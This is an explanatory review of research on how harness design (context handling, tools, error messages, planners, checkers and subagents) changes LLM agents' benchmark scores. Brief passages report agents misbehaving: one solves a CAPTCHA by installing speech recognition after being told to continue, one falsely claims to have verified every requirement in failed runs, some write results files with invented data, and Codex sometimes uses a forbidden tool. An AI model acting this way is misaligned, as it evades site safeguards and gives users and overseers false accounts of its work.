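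Shortening an agent's context seems to improve its results largely because the agent keeps searching. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Z.ai, gave up or gave an unconfirmed wrong answer in 58.2% of attempts. Prompting it to keep searching only lowered the rate to 57.8%. Replacing its history with a summary whenever the history reached 32,000 tokens cut the rate to 1.4% and raised accuracy from 33.8% to 49.0%. The agent also made 62.8 tool calls per question instead of 27.7, and in 41.6% of attempts it reached the limit of 100 turns without an answer.

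Prompt length alone may do little to reduce newer models' accuracy. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), researchers padded a prompt with unrelated puzzles until it grew from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 44.2% to 42.0% and GPT-5.4's from 28.2% to 24.6%, and chance could explain both declines. The experiment doesn't show how the first 99,000 tokens affected accuracy, but together with the search results, it suggests that an agent's own failed attempts can hurt its results more than the same amount of irrelevant text.

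### How large should the context window be?

Experiments with larger context windows have produced conflicting results. In *EdgeBench* (2026), researchers ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 42 tasks for up to 12 hours each, with a window of either 200,000 or a million tokens. The version with the larger window scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher at the end, although both versions could also save files and compact their history.

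Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026), in *No Reset*, found the reverse when they gave agents up to 40 bug reports from one software project in a single session. With a 200,000-token context window, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well as when each bug got a fresh session. With a million tokens, Opus 4.6 lost 7.1 points, GPT-5.4 lost 4.3 and DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 15.1. In the *EdgeBench* runs, the history came from the task the agent was still doing, while in these sessions most of it concerned earlier bugs. That may explain the different results, though the models and tasks also differed.

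Very small context windows also cause problems. When Froger and colleagues cut the window to 32,000 tokens for phone-assistant agents, the harness had to summarise often. Accuracy on separate tasks fell by 2 to 12 points. In continuous sessions, two of the three models wrote more because they had to regenerate details the summaries left out.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine older models on artificial tasks such as tracking account balances through a series of changes. Each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 when models had the full history and by about 0.50 when the history was shortened, so cutting the context made long tasks harder. Mittal concludes that these models failed because of the number of steps rather than the length of the text. Current models are much stronger, and real tasks rarely need every past detail, so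 the result is mainly a warning against cutting history blindly.

A harness can also cut an agent's memory selectively. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) kept the record of everything a coding agent had done but shortened older tool results as the context filled. With a window of only 20,480 tokens and eight minutes per attempt, the agent solved 72 of 169 problems from SWE-bench Verified, up from 43. Three other models also improved with the same harness, though Lewis had not adjusted it for them. With a wide window, the change made little difference on this benchmark. The new harness also intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled, so shorter tool results may not account for the whole gain.

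### Notes and files

Files let an agent keep information without filling the prompt. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent for the ARC-AGI-3 competition, where entrants had to run their systems offline on limited hardware. The agent tested ideas about a game with a few actions at a time, then saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts to files, which remained available when a new context window began. With an open model, it scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder attributes this score to a combination of many design and training choices. ARC Prize would exclude such a specialised harness from its official scores. Another entry, by Alexis Fox and co-authors, won the competition's first prize for papers. Faisal reports that it stores the complete history and lets the model search it with code, so nobody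 has to decide in advance what to discard.

Different kinds of notes may depend on each other. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) removed parts of a small model's harness one at a time. Removing a ledger, along with the controls that relied on it, lowered the score on unseen tasks by 0.145, and removing a file of lessons lowered it by 0.076. But the model scored no better with the ledger alone than with neither.

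Saved material can also preserve mistakes. In one of the *No Reset* sessions, an agent wrote a script that fetched at most 130 of a user's contacts, then reused it in later tasks without checking whether there were more. Across all the sessions, agents succeeded at 77.2% of tasks with scripts that had a fixed limit like this, compared with 86.7% of tasks with scripts that checked they had fetched everything. Editing can make notes worse, too. *Useful Memories Become Faulty* found that lessons a model kept rewriting did far more harm than a very long prompt.

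Training can teach a model to handle such leftovers. Froger and colleagues trained one copy of a model on separate assistant tasks and another on sequences of those tasks that followed a long earlier session. They tested both copies on the bug reports, a kind of task not included in this training. The first copy scored 21.9 points lower in continuous sessions than in fresh ones, and the second 6.0 points lower. The second copy still wrote about half as much as in fresh sessions, but it ran tests more than twice as often as the first copy.

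## How do tools and the feedback they return change an agent's results?

Most of what an agent can remember came from its tools. The tools a harness offers, and what they return after each call, can determine whether the agent solves a problem at all.

### An interface designed for models

In early 2024, agents that worked on software usually got the same command shell that programmers use. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) argued that language models are a new kind of user and need their own interface, much as programmers have code editors. They called this an agent-computer interface and said it should have simple commands that each get a lot done, give short but informative feedback, and catch common mistakes before they spread.

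Their harness, SWE-agent, added a few commands to the shell. A search command listed up to 50 matches and returned a request for a narrower query if there were more. A viewer showed 100 lines of a file at a time, and an edit command replaced a range of lines and displayed the result. If an edit broke the syntax, the harness discarded it and showed the agent the error. When a command printed nothing, the harness returned a sentence confirming that the command had run, the same remedy the tutorial author found for the silent heating tool.

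With OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 12.5% of the 2,294 problems in the original SWE-bench. The previous best was 3.8%, from a system that retrieved some files and wrote a fix without running anything. On a subset of 300 problems, SWE-agent solved 18.0%, compared with 11.0% for the same model with only a shell, when both had a worked example in their prompts. The paper's headline gain is larger, at 10.7 percentage points, because it compares SWE-agent with a shell agent that had no example.

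Yang and colleagues then changed one part of the interface at a time.

| Version of SWE-agent | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Complete | 18.0% |
| Edit command without the syntax check | 15.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| Search that shows matches one at a time | 12.0% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Viewer that shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer that shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| All earlier tool results kept in full, not just the last five | 15.0% |
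| No worked example | 16.3% |

A badly designed tool could be worse than none. Many editors let a person step through search results one by one and stop at the right one. With a search tool like this, the agent tended to look at every match until it ran out of money or context, and it did better with no search command. A three-point difference on this test is only nine problems, though, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

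### Do special tools still help?

A year later, the same team built a much simpler agent, mini-swe-agent. *The minimal AI software engineering agent* describes it as about 100 lines of code that give a model only a shell. The agent scores over 74% on SWE-bench Verified. With Claude Sonnet 4 it solved 65% of the problems, while Anthropic reported 70% for that model with an unpublished harness. The team concluded that better models no longer need much of the special interface from 2024. SWE-bench now uses mini-swe-agent for a leaderboard that compares models under identical conditions. The leaked answers in SWE-bench Verified may make a simple harness look better than it is.

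*From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) also treats agent-computer interfaces as temporary, but because it proposes redesigning software so that machines can use it directly. The small agent's scores suggest that, at least in programming, models have instead become better at using tools designed for people.

In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) replaced all of an agent's tools with a single one that runs Python or shell code. They tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5. Each agent attempted 100 software repairs and 93 computation tasks, such as processing data, three times with each set of tools. The choice of tools changed success rates by less than three percentage points, which chance could explain, but it affected cost more. The table compares the single tool with whichever was cheaper, the agent's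 usual tools or a shell with some tools for reading files.

| Agent | Cost of software repairs | Cost of computation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 14.4% higher (may be chance) | 24.6% lower |
| Codex | 19.9% lower | 6.7% lower (may be chance) |

On repairs, Codex saved money by combining several look-ups into one script. It made 17.1 tool calls per run instead of 22.9, and its scripts printed only the parts of a result it needed. The longest outputs shrank by more than half. Claude Code did not combine its calls. It also had to write a script for every change that its edit tool would have made directly, and its output tokens rose by 40%. Most of its extra cost came from tasks it failed or solved only some of the time. On tasks it usually solved with every set of tools, the single tool cost only 4.1% more. The Codex results depend on the model following its prompt, because the researchers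 couldn't switch off its editing tool and had to forbid it there. In the audited runs, Codex used the forbidden tool only 4 times, compared with 344 times in ordinary runs.

Removing tools made little difference to success because a shell can do the same jobs, but a tool that does something new can help an agent solve more problems. In *Code Isn't Memory*, Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) tested a structural code index, a database that records where a project defines each function and which functions call which others. An agent can search it in ordinary language or look up everything that calls a given function. They ran Claude Opus 4.7 on 91 programming tasks, three times with the index and three times without, and changed nothing else in the harness. The share of tasks solved rose from 41.9% to 50.4% with the index. Among tasks with valid runs of both versions, the gain was 7.9 points,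 which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.003). The cost per solved task fell from $2.84 to $2.30.

The index mainly helped the agent find the right part of the project. In 84.5% of runs with the index, the first five files the agent came across included one that needed changing, compared with 44.3% of runs without it. The success rate rose much less, because an agent that has found the right file can still write the wrong fix.

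The gain also depended on how poorly this harness, SuperCoder, found files without the index. With the same model, OpenCode, a harness that relies on ordinary text search, found a relevant file early on in 75.3% of runs. It solved 45.3% of the tasks, and the difference between that and SuperCoder's result with the index could be due to chance. A company whose harness already has good text search would therefore probably gain less than 8 points from an index. Bhola and colleagues work at SuperAGI, which makes SuperCoder.

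### Errors and recovery

Feedback from tools can also show an agent its errors, and adding repairs to McAteer's calculation of compounding errors shows how much this can matter. At 98% success per step, an agent gets all 50 steps of a task right about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). If the agent notices and repairs 80% of its errors, each step leaves an unrepaired error only 0.4% of the time (0.02 × 0.2). Its chance of finishing without one is then about 82% (0.996⁵⁰), so it completes more than twice as many tasks even though the model makes mistakes just as often.

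The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so a mistake at step 10 doesn't make one at step 11 more likely. It also assumes that repairs take no extra steps and that a single unrepaired error ruins the task. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls independent errors the textbook picture.

In practice, an agent's errors tend to come in groups. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more mistakes when their context already contains their own mistakes, and that prompting them to check their work doesn't fully solve this. Similarly, when SWE-agent set out to edit a file, it had a 90.5% chance of eventually making a valid edit, but after one failed edit the chance fell to 57.2%. Part of that drop may be because difficult edits are more likely to fail on both the first attempt and the next.

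In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 1,259 records of agents using desktop programs and websites, with models from 2025 and early 2026. They found 1,403 errors, and the agents recovered from 725 of them without help. The recovery rate was 54.8% on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks. If the 50-step agent recovered from errors at these rates instead of 80%, it would finish about 64% of its tasks at the desktop rate and 51% at the web rate. Half of the recoveries took no more than two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, although one took 78 steps.

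Among runs that contained errors, agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from only some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Errors are probably easier to repair in easy tasks, so recovery may not explain the whole difference. The calculation is too strict, because agents completed some tasks without recovering from any of their errors.

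### How a harness reports an error

Even the position of an error message can matter. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested 13 open models, all small by current standards, with errors that called for different responses. An agent should repeat the call if a server is briefly unavailable, but stop and tell the user if it lacks permission.

Harnesses normally return an error as the result of the tool call. With errors returned this way, five of the six models in the first experiment retried the call after a temporary error in at most 37% of cases. When the researchers instead removed the failed call from the history and described it in a note attached to the user's message, the same five models responded correctly almost every time.

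This change made Meta's Llama 3.1 8B keep calling the tool when it should have stopped. Adding the instruction "Do not call any tool again" made no difference, and the model stopped in none of 60 cases. When the researchers kept the failed call in the history and put the note in a new user message after it, the model stopped in 59 of 60.

Woo and colleagues built this second arrangement into the software that runs the models, with a sentence of advice for each type of error. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberate tool failures, it raised success after visible errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on another benchmark, Loud/Quiet. The software identified the type of error and gave the right advice for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's visible errors, so better detection might help more.

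In another test, a coding agent needed data from a service that refused access. With the notes, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without them, it reported the problem in 67% of runs with one model and 50% with another. It wrote a results file anyway in 33% and 50% of runs, respectively, and that file could only contain invented data. The test had only six tasks per model. Advising an agent to retry can also be dangerous, because repeating a payment may charge the customer twice.

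Advice about how to recover from tool errors doesn't reliably help agents. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) caused tool errors while agents worked with files and issues in GitLab, a system for managing software projects. Gupta compared advice with a neutral reminder three times. Advice lowered the success rate by 8.33 points in the first comparison, made no difference in the second and raised it by 1.06 points in the third, though missing results make the last two figures uncertain. On new tasks, agents reached a correct result in 161 of 192 runs with a revised policy, compared with 142 with neutral feedback. The revision helped GPT-4o mini, an old model, while newer models could already complete the tasks where recovery was possible.

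### Five models in different harnesses

Stronger models need less advice, but they still depend on what their harness returns. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five leading models in four harnesses on three benchmarks. They also ran Claude in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT in OpenAI's Codex, making 66 configurations and 6,204 scored runs in total. The benchmarks were TUA-Bench (120 general command-line tasks), ALE-CLI (99 professional tasks) and the 63 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks that don't need a high-end graphics processor. The table gives the share of the Terminal-Bench tasks each model solved. DSH is DeepSeek's harness, and PI is a minimal one with four tools.

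| Model | OpenHands | DSH | PI | openJiuwen | Native harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 34.9% | 30.2% | 41.3% | 49.2% (Claude Code) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60.3% | 54.0% | 55.6% (Codex) |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.3% | 42.9% | 31.7% | 41.3% | not tested |
| Kimi K3 | 11.1% | 17.5% | 11.1% | 28.6% | not tested |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2% | 9.5% | 6.3% | 7.9% | DSH |

Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-6 Astra by 8 points in OpenHands and lost to it by 30 in PI, so someone who tested the models in only one harness would have picked a different model depending on which harness they used.

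No harness was best for every model, and the best harness for a model usually changed with the benchmark. Claude did best in Claude Code on TUA-Bench and ALE-CLI but in OpenHands on Terminal-Bench. GPT did best in openJiuwen on TUA-Bench and in PI on the other two, but never in Codex. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the exception, doing best in openJiuwen on all three benchmarks, by 5.6 to 11.1 points.

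Spending more didn't reliably help either. On Terminal-Bench, GPT cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in DSH, where it solved fewer tasks despite more than four times as many model calls. Claude in PI cost $20.28 per task and was unsuccessful.

Li and colleagues counted only one run per task and didn't measure how much scores vary between runs, so some of the smaller gaps may be noise. The harnesses also differed in many ways at once. openJiuwen comes without a ready-made coding agent, so the researchers assembled one from its parts. On TUA-Bench and Terminal-Bench, they had this agent report the remaining time before every call, which may have helped its scores.

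### Where the runs broke down

To find out why the harnesses' results differed so much, Li and colleagues compared ten pairs of Terminal-Bench runs, each with the same model and task in OpenHands and PI. The runs contained 192 signs of failure that the model could act on, such as an error message or a failed test. The model responded to 180 of them without a prompt from the harness. It most often diagnosed the problem or made a specific fix, which worked in 116 of 133 cases. The models were good at repairing failures they could detect, so much depended on whether the harness reported failures in a form they could use.

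A command that never finishes gives no such signal unless the harness has a time limit. PI's shell has none by default, and 34 of its runs on TUA-Bench and Terminal-Bench ended with the agent waiting for a command that never returned. In one task, Kimi K3 had to move some text in an image. It started the image editor GIMP with a script that didn't tell the program to quit, so GIMP waited for more input. In PI, Kimi waited too, until the task's 40 minutes ran out. Kimi made the same mistake in openJiuwen, where the shell stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi worked out the cause and found that GIMP had already saved the image, which was partly luck. It checked the image and passed after 11 minutes.

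GPT-6 Astra avoided much of this problem by setting its own time limit on 56% to 67% of its shell commands in PI, so a harness with few safeguards suits a model that adds its own.

OpenHands ends a run when the agent repeats the same failing action several times. This safeguard is meant to stop agents that are stuck, but it sometimes did harm. It ended 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi had been sending an edit command without the required text. Only one of these runs scored above zero. In a task about repairing a payments system, Kimi had finished its design but had not written any code when it sent the same faulty command four times and OpenHands ended the run. The same design passed in PI and openJiuwen. Kimi avoided the mistake in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files.

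The harnesses also differed in how they handled replies cut off at the maximum length. PI ended the run, OpenHands let the agent continue, and openJiuwen asked the model to continue and kept its partial reasoning. openJiuwen resumed 100 runs this way, and 48 of them scored above zero.

These differences help explain why GPT did well in PI and Kimi did well in openJiuwen. Dropped connections to the model also interrupted 25 of Kimi's Terminal-Bench runs in PI, which counted as failures. The differences explain Claude's results less well, even though Claude had the largest drop on Terminal-Bench, from 36 solved tasks in OpenHands to 19 in PI.

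A prompt from the harness can also raise a score by leading the agent to do something many users would not want. In one task, GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep programs out. In PI, DSH and openJiuwen, it stopped and asked the user to solve the test. PI and DSH ended the run there, with a score of zero. openJiuwen sends a standard message telling the agent to continue if it stops without declaring the task complete. After two such messages, Astra installed speech recognition software, solved the audio version of the CAPTCHA and got full marks.

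The most common problem at the end of a run was a false report of success. Kimi failed 45 of the 63 Terminal-Bench tasks in openJiuwen, its best harness. It ended 35 of those failed runs with a final report, and each time it claimed to have verified every requirement. In three cases it had noticed a discrepancy but attributed it to something outside its own work, such as a fault in its test. The agent never sees the tests that determine its score, so it has to devise its own, and those can be wrong.

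One task was to design the chip for an 8-bit game console whose video output had to match a reference exactly. Kimi wrote its own model of the console and compared the two outputs. It fixed several real defects, but a few differences remained. It then compared frame 40 of the chip's output with frame 60 of its own model's, found no differences, and concluded the chip was perfect. openJiuwen prompted Kimi to recheck all the requirements before finishing, as openJiuwen did in 54 of the 63 tasks. Kimi spent seven more turns on this but used the same faulty comparison, and 123 of the 61,440 pixels were still wrong. In DSH, Kimi found and fixed the remaining defect and passed every test.

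## Do planning steps, checkers and subagents improve results?

When Kimi designed its console chip, a prompt to recheck every requirement led it to repeat the same faulty test. Many harnesses go further than prompting and make the agent plan before it acts, use a second model call to judge the work, or divide the task among several agents. With strong models, these additions often improve results little for what they cost, but in some cases they make an unreliable agent reliable.

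### Five ways to organise the work

In a plain loop such as ReAct, the model may well plan and check its work, but nothing in the harness makes it do so. Codex works in much the same way, with a longer prompt and a better tool for editing files. Four other designs add steps or agents to this loop:

- A planner and an executor. The harness first asks the model for a written plan and gives it no tools. It then starts a fresh prompt with the plan and the tools, and the model carries the plan out. For the Django bug, the plan might be to find the username validators, change the pattern, and test a name that ends in a line break.
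- Triframe, a harness from the research organisation METR. Before each action, an adviser suggests a strategy, several actors each propose an action, and several raters compare the proposals. The harness runs only the proposal with the highest rating, so every command takes many calls to the model.
- A checker. Ordinary software, or another call to a model, compares the agent's work with a specification and returns any failures for the agent to fix. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) describes a harness with a planner, a generator that writes the code and an evaluator, which built complete applications over several hours.
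- Parallel subagents. A main agent sends written instructions to other agents, which work at the same time in their own context windows and report back. The main agent then has to fit the pieces together.

### METR's comparison

METR uses ReAct and Triframe for most of its measurements, and some readers suspected that Claude Code and Codex would do much better. In February 2026 it tested this by running Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, then comparing the results with its earlier ones for Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. It measured each agent's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the agent completes half the time.

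Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. A bootstrap sample imitates rerunning the experiment. The analyst draws the same number of tasks at random from the real results, with repeats allowed, and recalculates both time horizons. Doing this thousands of times shows how much the outcome depends on which tasks happened to be in the test. The first comparison is close to an even split, so it gives little reason to favour either harness. In the second, Triframe came out ahead in about 85% of samples, which favours Triframe but falls short of the usual standard for ruling out chance. Neither result shows that the harnesses are equal, since noise could hide a moderate difference.

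Claude Code and Codex might have needed more tokens than the simpler harnesses. METR had given Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens and GPT-5 16 million in every harness. A plot of scores against tokens used showed that Opus 4.5 in Claude Code still seemed to be improving near the limit, so METR ran that combination again with 32 million tokens, and the time horizon barely changed.

Some failures came from features meant to help. The prompts in Claude Code and Codex tell the model to keep a to-do list on long tasks. In one run, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, realised at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. Another task limited how many times the model could query a function. In several runs, Opus 4.5 used most of its queries in a script that didn't print the answers, so it learned nothing from them. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more "if you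 want", although no user was there to reply.

The comparison is limited because people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and correct the agent as it works, while METR ran the agents without such help. METR also thinks that a few prompt changes, such as telling the agent not to give up early, could improve both products moderately. It had preliminary evidence that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so each product was probably compared with the stronger of METR's two harnesses for its model.

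### Planning and rating on GAIA

Starace (2026) tested planning more directly in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, and registered his hypotheses before collecting data. GAIA is a set of questions for a general assistant that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models on 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions, with three attempts at each.

He compared ReAct, a planner with an executor, and a loop of planner, actor and rater. The loop was loosely modelled on Triframe, but its rater judges the actor's answer and can send it back for a revised plan, whereas Triframe's raters choose among actions before any is taken. The table shows the share of Level 2 attempts that were correct. It excludes 242 attempts in which Claude models hit a fault in the software connecting them to Anthropic's service.

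| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Planner and executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

Of his four hypotheses, one held, one held for some models, and two failed:

- The choice of harness would change at least one model's Level 1 score by 10 points or more. This held. Haiku's scores there differed by 25 points.
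- The strongest models would depend least on the harness. This failed at Level 2, where the largest gap within one model, 28 points, belonged to Opus 4.7. Among the Claude models it did hold at Level 1, with gaps of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus.
- The loop with a rater would beat ReAct at Level 2 but not at Level 1. This held for the Claude models, apart from a gain for Sonnet at Level 1. The Level 2 gains for Gemini and GPT-5.5 could be chance.
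- The planner and executor would do especially well on questions with attached files. This failed, though only 16 questions had suitable files.

The 28-point gap for Opus is probably too large. The software fault affected only the two structured harnesses, and it tended to occur after the harness had removed older material from a long history. Excluding the affected attempts may therefore have removed some of the harder ones. If those attempts are counted as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points.

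A more serious problem with any comparison to ReAct here is that the agents had different tools. Starace's ReAct agent had a web browser that it had to steer from page to page, while the other two agents had a search tool and a text editor. Some of the other two agents' advantage may come from these tools, which could also explain why the ReAct agents made 22 tool calls per Level 2 attempt and the others fewer than nine. Starace also switched off private reasoning for every model, so requiring a plan may have made the models do thinking that they would normally do unprompted.

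The fairest comparison is between the two structured harnesses, which had the same tools. Opus and Sonnet did about equally well with and without the rater. Gemini scored 10.8 points higher without it, and that combination also had the lowest cost per correct answer at both levels. Haiku scored twice as high with the rater. The rater can trigger a new plan, which lets a weak model recover from a bad plan it would otherwise follow to the end.

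### Checking against a specification

A model used as a rater relies only on its own judgement, whereas a test against a specification gives the same result every time. In *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?*, the programmer Naresh Jain (2026) measured how much such tests help. He is the founder of Specmatic, which makes tools for testing software services against specifications, and expected the harness to save tokens and make agents more reliable.

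Each agent had to build a service that lets customers search for products. The service had to check incoming requests, call another company system for orders, and publish one search result to a message queue. All agents got the same detailed description. Those with the harness also got formal specifications with worked examples, which Jain calls guides, and tools that tested the service while they built it, which he calls sensors. He then ran 178 acceptance tests that no agent had seen and accepted a service only if it passed all of them.

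| GPT-6 Sol, average of ten runs | Without the harness | With the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted services | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Tokens | 1.08 million | 11.33 million |
| Time | 6 min 51 s | 19 min 53 s |
| Cost | $0.41 | $2.68 |

The harness increased GPT-6 Sol's token use more than tenfold, but Sol's results left no room for improvement. With GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, the harness raised the number of accepted services from 3 of 10 to 10 of 10, a difference too large to explain by luck. Luna with the harness cost about $0.27 per run, a third less than Sol without it, so the harness made Luna the better value.

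Luna had come close without the harness. *Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026), a summary of Jain's results on a blog written by an AI agent, reports that each of Luna's rejected services passed at least 144 of the 178 tests. Most of the mistakes were where the service connects to other systems. For example, when an order timed out, the service returned an error instead of a link for checking on it later, and one program read a setting called ORDER_API_API_KEY when the real name was ORDER_API_KEY. Tests easily catch such mistakes, and a model can fix them once it is told about them.

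Jain tested only one new service, which had an unusually thorough description. He always used guides and sensors together, so we can't tell which helped Luna more. For a model that succeeds every time, he now suggests running the tests once at the end, but he hasn't measured how well that works.

Using a weak language model as a checker can make results worse. *Harness-Zero* (2026) gave agents a reviewer that could replace their next step. The reviewer ran on the same model as the agent and, without added guidance, had no extra knowledge. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model, the reviewer replaced 66% of the steps it reviewed, and the agent's score on a test called USPTO fell from 16% to 12%. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored about 33% with or without review. When the reviewer also had guidance developed for such tasks, the scores rose to 36% for Qwen and 57% for DeepSeek.

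### Dividing a program among subagents

Users can turn on subagents in Codex and Claude Code with a one-sentence request, and they pay for them whether or not they help. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compared a single Codex agent with one that could delegate to up to 20 others. The tasks came from ProgramBench, where an agent rebuilds an existing program, and from NL2Repo, where it writes a Python library from a description.

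On 30 random ProgramBench tasks, subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by 1.2 to 4.7 points, depending on the model, at about three times the cost. One task accounted for more than half of the largest gain. On NL2Repo, subagents raised the score from 67.7% to 70.6% at 3.8 times the cost. When Lyu and colleagues compared the setups at equal cost, a single agent did at least as well as one with subagents. Subagents that used a cheaper model lowered the scores and still raised the cost. Subagents cut run time on NL2Repo from 27 minutes to 19, but saved no time on ProgramBench, where tests can pass only after the parts are joined into a working program.

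The gains were larger on hard tasks. To find out why, the researchers read 17 single-agent runs on hard tasks, and in all of them the agent had stopped right after one of its own checks passed. On a database tool, those checks had never connected to a database. So the researchers tried adding one instruction to the single agent's prompt, telling it to run the original program through all its options before writing any code and to compare every recorded behaviour before finishing.

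| Model, on 16 hard tasks | Score alone | Gain from subagents | Gain from the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | 8.8 points | 6.7 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | 6.0 points | 0.8 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | 2.8 points | −1.5 points |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction produced about three-quarters of the gain from subagents and raised the cost by 50%, compared with 275% for subagents. GPT-6.1 Sol already worked for more than an hour before stopping, so it had less to gain from either method. GPT-6 Sol is harder to explain because it barely checked more when told to, yet subagents still helped it. The agent also needs something to check its work against. On four NL2Repo tasks, which have no original program to run, telling the agent to check every example in the description lowered the score each time.

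In runs of many hours, starting a new context window helped by itself. The researchers took code on which a single agent had nearly stopped making progress, then had one agent continue the old session and another start with an empty history. The agent with the empty history improved the code faster in the first hour in all six comparisons. In one comparison, the agent in the old session spent that hour on the only open item in its notes, while the agents in new sessions tested the program broadly and found other faults. A harness can get this benefit by restarting one agent, without any subagents.

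Agents that delegated also wrote better organised code. When building a tool to display differences between files, a single agent put all 7,728 lines in one file, while a main agent and its subagents produced 22 files. This was the only one of three tasks where subagents did clearly better in very long runs at equal cost. But dividing the work can also leave gaps. When rebuilding the programming language Lua, the main agent wrote the core and gave each of nine libraries to a subagent. Two of the libraries needed access to the core's record of which functions were running, but no agent had the job of providing it. This omission caused 69 of the 76 test failures that a single agent avoided.

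### Separate agents in the same code

Subagents share a main agent that has the whole task, but two programmers who each send an agent into the same project may not know about each other. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built 155 pairs of requests to study this situation in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*. In their simplest example, one request is to sort a list without regard to capital letters and the other is to allow descending order. Both agents rewrite the same line, and keeping only one version loses the other feature. They call such pairs contradictory, although one careful edit can satisfy both requests. In complementary pairs, the two pieces of code must work together, for instance by using the same format for data that one passes to the other.

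The table shows the share of pairs in which Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests. There were 50 contradictory pairs and 35 complementary pairs. Costs are relative to one agent that gets both requests.

| Arrangement | Contradictory | Cost | Complementary | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| One agent after the other | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
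| In parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
| In parallel, aware of each other | 26% | 1.14 | 60% | 1.21 |
| In parallel, with messages | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
| In parallel, with messages, told each other's request | 56% | 2.74 | 83% | 1.31 |

Having the agents work in turn recovered most of the loss at almost no extra cost, because the second agent could see what the first had done. Giving each agent another turn cost much more and didn't reliably help. The same pattern appeared in six combinations of harness and open model, where average success on contradictory pairs rose from 19% when agents worked in parallel to 60% when they worked in turn. The pairs were chosen to cause conflicts, so these figures can't be used to predict how often agents in a real company would conflict.

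In 58% of the parallel failures on contradictory pairs, each agent's code passed its own tests, but no way of merging the two passed both sets of tests. In half of the failures on complementary pairs, the code merged without a conflict but didn't work, because the agents had chosen different names or data formats.

Messages helped little, even though the agents usually discussed the right code and often reached a definite agreement. The agents sent messages early, but about a third went unread, and the recipient had read fewer than a quarter before its first edit. In some pairs, the agents agreed on a sound design but each left the merging to the other. When Mediratta and colleagues told both agents about both requests, most pairs agreed on who would edit the disputed code. Runs with such an agreement succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest.

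### When does extra structure pay?

The additions that worked best gave an agent information it didn't otherwise have. Luna got test results, GPT-5.6 Sol got the behaviour of the original program, and when two agents worked in turn, the second got the first one's code. A step that only prescribes the order of work gives the agent no new information. *The harness that decides least wins* (Alfred and Bob, 2026), which reports a small test by the company Workloft, compared a compulsory sequence of exploring, planning, coding and checking with a minimal loop. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both passed every ordinary task either way, and the minimal loop was 13% to 17% cheaper. The compulsory version failed only on a build that took 35 seconds, mainly because it also cut off every command after 20 seconds.

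The main evidence that planning helps comes from Starace's results, but his models ran without private reasoning and his ReAct agents had different tools. A planning step may still be worth trying with a model that doesn't reason before it acts.

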